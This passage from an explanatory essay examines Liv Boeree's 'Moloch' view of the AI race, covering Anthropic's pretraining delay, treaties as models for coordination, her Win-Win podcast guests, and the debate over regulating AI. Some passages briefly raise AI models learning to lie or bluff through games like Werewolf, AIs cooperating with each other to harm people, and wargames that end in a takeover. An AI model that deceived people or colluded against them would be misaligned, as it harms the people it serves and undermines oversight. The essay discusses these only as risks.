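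Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei then announced a more direct sacrifice. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), no incident prompted the decision, and the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

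It seems to delay the technology itself much less. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this was probably a slight underestimate, but it is only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. This probably also makes the sacrifice smaller than it sounds, since the company is giving up some time with a new model rather than six weeks of progress.

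Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to improve later ones. Lifland expected that if this wait stayed in force while AI took over AI research, it would do more than the pretraining delay, pushing back the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants for the whole industry would gain about four months, less than the extra year or two that he wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk.

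The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the new offer, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post was more generous, noting that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models to making them safe. That is close to Boeree's 2023 suggestion that labs compete over how much they devote to alignment. But a lab acting alone can give up only about as much as its lead allows, and Amodei puts that lead at a few months at most.

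## The Win-Win podcast and proposals for coordination

Boeree spent so long dressing up as Moloch for her videos that she began to wonder who its opposite would be. She reasoned that if Moloch is the god of contests that leave everybody worse off, there ought to be a god of healthy ones, and the only name she could think of was Win-Win. She told Clearer Thinking that Win-Win is mischievous and loves a quick zero-sum contest, but is wise enough to know when to compete and when to cooperate. Moloch has to win every game it plays, an attitude she recognises from her youth, when missing the top mark in an exam could make her miserable.

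Boeree called the Win-Win character her "hand-wavy solution to the Moloch problem" and said that she lacked the knowledge to devise mathematically rigorous solutions but could "paint a vibe" of what the world needs more of. A lab chief who wanted to behave like Win-Win would still have to find out whether rivals were being careful, and the character doesn't show how.

Boeree looks for more specific answers in her podcast, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree*, which she describes as an exploration of "the games that drive our world". Her guests have included economists, politicians and campaigners as well as AI researchers.

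### Changing the rules or the players

Boeree sees two ways out of a Moloch trap. People can redesign the rules so that the harmful move no longer benefits the player who makes it, or the players can recognize where the game is heading and accept a small loss for the good of the whole. She said that both seemed "equally impossible, frankly" as ways to rid the media of clickbait. Later in the same conversation, she said that many traps probably need both.

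The factories on the river show how much people would have to care about each other for the second route to work. A factory that skips its filter gains 1 while its neighbour loses 2, so it will filter if it cares more than half as much about its neighbour's losses as about its own. With ten factories, the other nine lose a total of 18 from each outflow, so caring more than one-eighteenth as much is enough. Boeree may therefore be right that a modest change of heart could rescue a large group. But a factory that doesn't care at all still gains by polluting, and if one reckless lab can cause a disaster, persuading nine labs out of ten isn't enough.

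She is hopeful about this route because people are good at punishing selfishness. She argues that in hunter-gatherer tribes, gossip exposed anyone who took more than a fair share, and the others threw them out. Her modern examples are animal welfare, where she thinks attitudes changed before the law did, and the end of slavery. Slavery is a poor example, because the people it harmed most were not the ones competing. It also took an Act of Parliament to end it in most British colonies and a civil war to end it in the United States, rather than a change of heart among slaveholders.

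Among changes to the rules, Boeree is most excited by zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use them in disarmament, so that inspectors could confirm that an object is a nuclear weapon without learning how it works. An AI lab might similarly prove to its rivals that it had kept a training run below an agreed size, without revealing how good its model was. But the proof would cover only the computing that the lab chose to show, so somebody would still have to check that it wasn't training another model elsewhere.

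Greenberg also suggested Kickstarter as a model, since it takes backers' money only if enough people pledge. Labs could sign a pause that took effect only once all had signed, so that none risked slowing down alone. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could sign and then cheat, whereas Kickstarter's backers have to hand over the money.

### Three treaties

Boeree takes much of her hope from three agreements she considers escapes from Moloch: the Montreal Protocol, the treaties that cut nuclear arsenals, and the Antarctic Treaty. All three worked from the top down, although she had called the bottom-up approach one of the most promising.

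The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Governments first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs and later to end it. Every country has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Boeree said that this should have been too hard to coordinate, because CFCs were cheap and worked well. But the United States was not in a trap, because it stood to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. An official estimate from the 1980s put the cost of the cuts to the country at $21 billion and the benefit, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion. If it had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion.

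Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support an international limit. Other governments had less reason to join, so the protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich countries later paid poorer ones to switch. Cheating was also hard to hide. When factories in eastern China released a banned CFC after 2012, monitoring stations detected it in the air, and emissions fell after scientists published the evidence.

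Boeree said in November 2023 that the world had about 60,000 nuclear weapons 30 years earlier and around 13,000 at the time she spoke. Her figures are roughly right, though 60,000 fits 1990 better than 1993. The total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 12,512 in January 2023 and 12,241 in January 2025, about four-fifths below her starting figure. But these totals include retired warheads waiting for dismantlement, and the number available for military use rose slightly between those two dates, from 9,576 to 9,614. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

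She credits treaties with the reduction, but the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for the weapons. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The treaties mostly limited missiles, launchers and bombers, which satellites could see and inspectors could count. Neither side needed to catch every violation, because a country with thousands of warheads can still deter an attack even if its rival hides a hundred.

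The Antarctic Treaty required even less of its members. Twelve countries signed it in 1959, agreeing to keep the continent peaceful and to set aside their territorial disputes without dropping their claims. They also gave one another's observers access to any station at any time. Boeree pointed out that Antarctica probably has plenty of resources, but mining them would have been extremely expensive. Nobody had a profitable mine to close when the members agreed to ban mining in 1991.

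AI has some of the features that made these agreements work. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres are visible from space. Inspectors could therefore count chips somewhat as they counted missiles. But unlike a missile, the same chip can be used for different purposes, such as answering customers' questions or training a new model. A limit on computing power would also weaken over time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a limit set at an eighth of what a dangerous model needs today would be too loose within two years.

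A small violation could also matter more than with nuclear weapons, because a lab with a secret lead might use its AI to extend that lead, whereas a hidden warhead doesn't help to build the next one. And the labs would have to give up something they already expect to be very profitable. AI's closest equivalent to the Antarctic Treaty may have been a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico, to which The Last Invention traces the beginnings of the AI safety movement. Researchers had little to lose then by promising to cooperate, but they had no inspectors to hold anyone to the promise.

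### Guests from the labs

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He explained in Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* that he had gradually lost hope that the company would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) responsibly. Boeree admires this kind of gossip, but OpenAI had given its former staff a strong incentive to avoid it. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this put shares worth most of his family's wealth at risk. OpenAI later dropped the requirement.

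He appeared on Win-Win in April 2025, in the episode *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI*. He mainly argued that tabletop wargames, in which people act out the decisions of governments and labs, are one of the best ways to prepare for advanced AI. Boeree and her co-host, Igor Kurganov, repeated that claim in their introduction to the episode. They also discussed with him whether OpenAI's behaviour could be justified.

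Many of the wargames end with one person taking over the world. This doesn't fit Boeree's description of the race as "lose-lose", because someone wins. A leader who expects to be that person may want to race even if everybody else would prefer to stop. The results depend on what the players and organisers already believe, so they aren't forecasts, but they do suggest that an agreement between labs has to deal with ambition as well as fear.

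Emmett Shear ran OpenAI for about three days in November 2023, between Sam Altman's dismissal and return. He now runs Softmax, which experiments with small AI agents in virtual worlds. On the podcast in September 2025, he argued that trying to control AI by building fixed values into it is bound to fail. He prefers "organic alignment", in which AIs learn to care about people as members of the same group, much as cells come to work together in a body. He would also like superintelligence to emerge as a society of different AIs instead of a single system.

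Boeree called the conversation "groundbreaking", but it also covered the obvious difficulty that agents aligned with each other aren't necessarily aligned with humans. A group of AIs could cooperate very well and harm us, as companies in a cartel harm their customers. The comparison with cells isn't entirely reassuring either, because cancer begins when some cells stop cooperating, and the body needs an immune system to deal with them. Even if Shear is right, his proposal wouldn't end the race, because a lab trying organic alignment would need time to test it while its rivals went ahead.

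John Schultz, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, appeared on the podcast in February 2026 to discuss Game Arena, a project that tests language models by having them play games. The models had played 900,000 hands of poker, as well as Werewolf, in which some players must lie about who they are. Schultz presented games as a useful way to measure what models can do and how safe they are. The episode also covered whether games could teach models to cooperate and whether learning social games could make them dangerous. A model that learns to bluff well in poker might also bluff in other settings.

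Boeree disclosed that the episode was part of a paid partnership, her channel's first. She said that the views were her own but that there were "direct financial incentives" behind the interview. By her own account of Moloch, incentives can influence decent people. A podcaster who wants another partnership with a lab has a reason to soften her criticism of it, though one disclosed payment doesn't show that Boeree has done so.

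No sitting head of a frontier lab was a guest on episodes 37 to 55, which TuneIn dates from March 2025 to April 2026. Boeree has therefore not used those episodes to put her TED talk's request directly to the people it was meant for. The podcast's total audience is unclear. On Castbox, a small podcast app, *Win-Win with Liv Boeree* had 154 subscribers and 3,890 plays in March 2026, but most people listen to podcasts elsewhere. Neither those figures nor the fact that some guests work at labs is evidence that she has changed what any lab does.

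### Stop, wait or speed up

Boeree's guests also disagree about whether anyone should slow AI down. In May 2025 she interviewed the heads of two organisations that campaign on the dangers of AI, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both men argued that nobody should build superintelligence.

Their position changes the game between the two labs. In the earlier example, careful labs get 4 each because being careful removes the risk of disaster. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, careful labs may face the same 50% risk as reckless ones. They would then get 2 each, no more than if both had rushed, so an agreement to be careful would achieve nothing and only an agreement not to build superintelligence would help.

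Aguirre has proposed legal limits on the computing power used for AI and more work on AI tools for particular jobs. Such tools are the closest AI equivalent to the chemicals that replaced CFCs, though they are a less complete substitute than those chemicals were in refrigerators. A company looking for new drugs might be satisfied with a system that only designs molecules, but a firm that wants AI to replace an entire office needs something more general.

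Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the greater danger may be that human institutions are too inflexible. He told Boeree in January 2026 that how quickly people adopt AI matters more than its raw ability, and that fears of mass unemployment and the collapse of civilisation are often exaggerated. If hospitals and governments take years to change how they work, people have longer to notice problems. Slow adoption is less reassuring about the labs, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

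Cowen also thinks that people worried about AI give markets too little attention. The usual argument is that investors who expected a catastrophe would have less reason to save, which would push up interest rates. If rates have not risen, that is some evidence against an imminent disaster, but it is hard to profit from predicting human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect. Market prices also leave out externalities, which are central to Boeree's complaint. For example, a company's shares may rise when it saves money by polluting a river.

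Accelerationists welcome the competition that Boeree wants to restrain. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, the same month as her TED talk. He argued that free markets and technology drive human progress, and that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Others in the movement add that many competing developers are the best protection against one taking control, as happens in Kokotajlo's wargames.

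Boeree agrees with some of this. She told Greenberg that capitalism has created more prosperity than any other system, but that its "fatal flaw" is to reduce everything to a single measure such as profit. She also doesn't object to a faster race if powerful AI turns out to be easy to align. Without any risk of disaster, two labs that both rushed would get 4 each, the same as two careful ones, and the race would resemble a price war between shops. She therefore disagrees with accelerationists mainly about how dangerous AI is.

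About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if AI could have prevented every one of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save more lives in expectation than it lost if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. An accelerationist could reply that the danger is smaller than that, or that a delay would only let someone less careful take the lead.

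### The anti-debate

In April 2026 Boeree released an "anti-debate" between Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration. She asked them whether it was time for government to regulate advanced AI or better to leave it to the market and technology executives (Boeree, 2026, *Anti-Debate*). Stephanie Lepp of Synthesis Media devised the format, which begins like an ordinary debate, with opening statements, rebuttals and a free exchange. Each speaker then makes the best case for the other's view and attacks their own, before they look for a solution both could accept. The ordinary debate took about 30 minutes and the later steps about 41, including 26 on the search for a solution.

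In her announcement, Boeree didn't name a solution that Kokotajlo and Ball had agreed on. She asked readers which speaker they found more compelling and how she could improve the format, which she described as experimental. The two were a fairly easy pair to try the method on, because in 2024 they had jointly called for AI companies to be more open about their models and for legal protection for whistleblowers. Kokotajlo has also found agreement without the method. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had expected a debate when Kokotajlo met the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026, but that the two agreed on much more than he had thought they would. They agreed, for instance, that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty.

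Ball and Kokotajlo disagree largely about when governments should act. Ball told Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and that AI could help people make biological weapons. But he thinks a democratic government is supposed to react to what the public wants, and in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* he argued against a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists agree it is safe. Kokotajlo wants governments to act earlier. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes his "AI 2040: Plan A" as a way to delay superintelligence so that the disruption it causes doesn't outweigh the benefits.

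The Montreal Protocol gives Ball some support, since governments signed it two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. They could wait because the damage built up over decades and was mostly reversible. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which would leave governments little time to react. If superintelligence is closer to 20 years away, Ball's approach is much safer, provided people can recover from the first serious accident.
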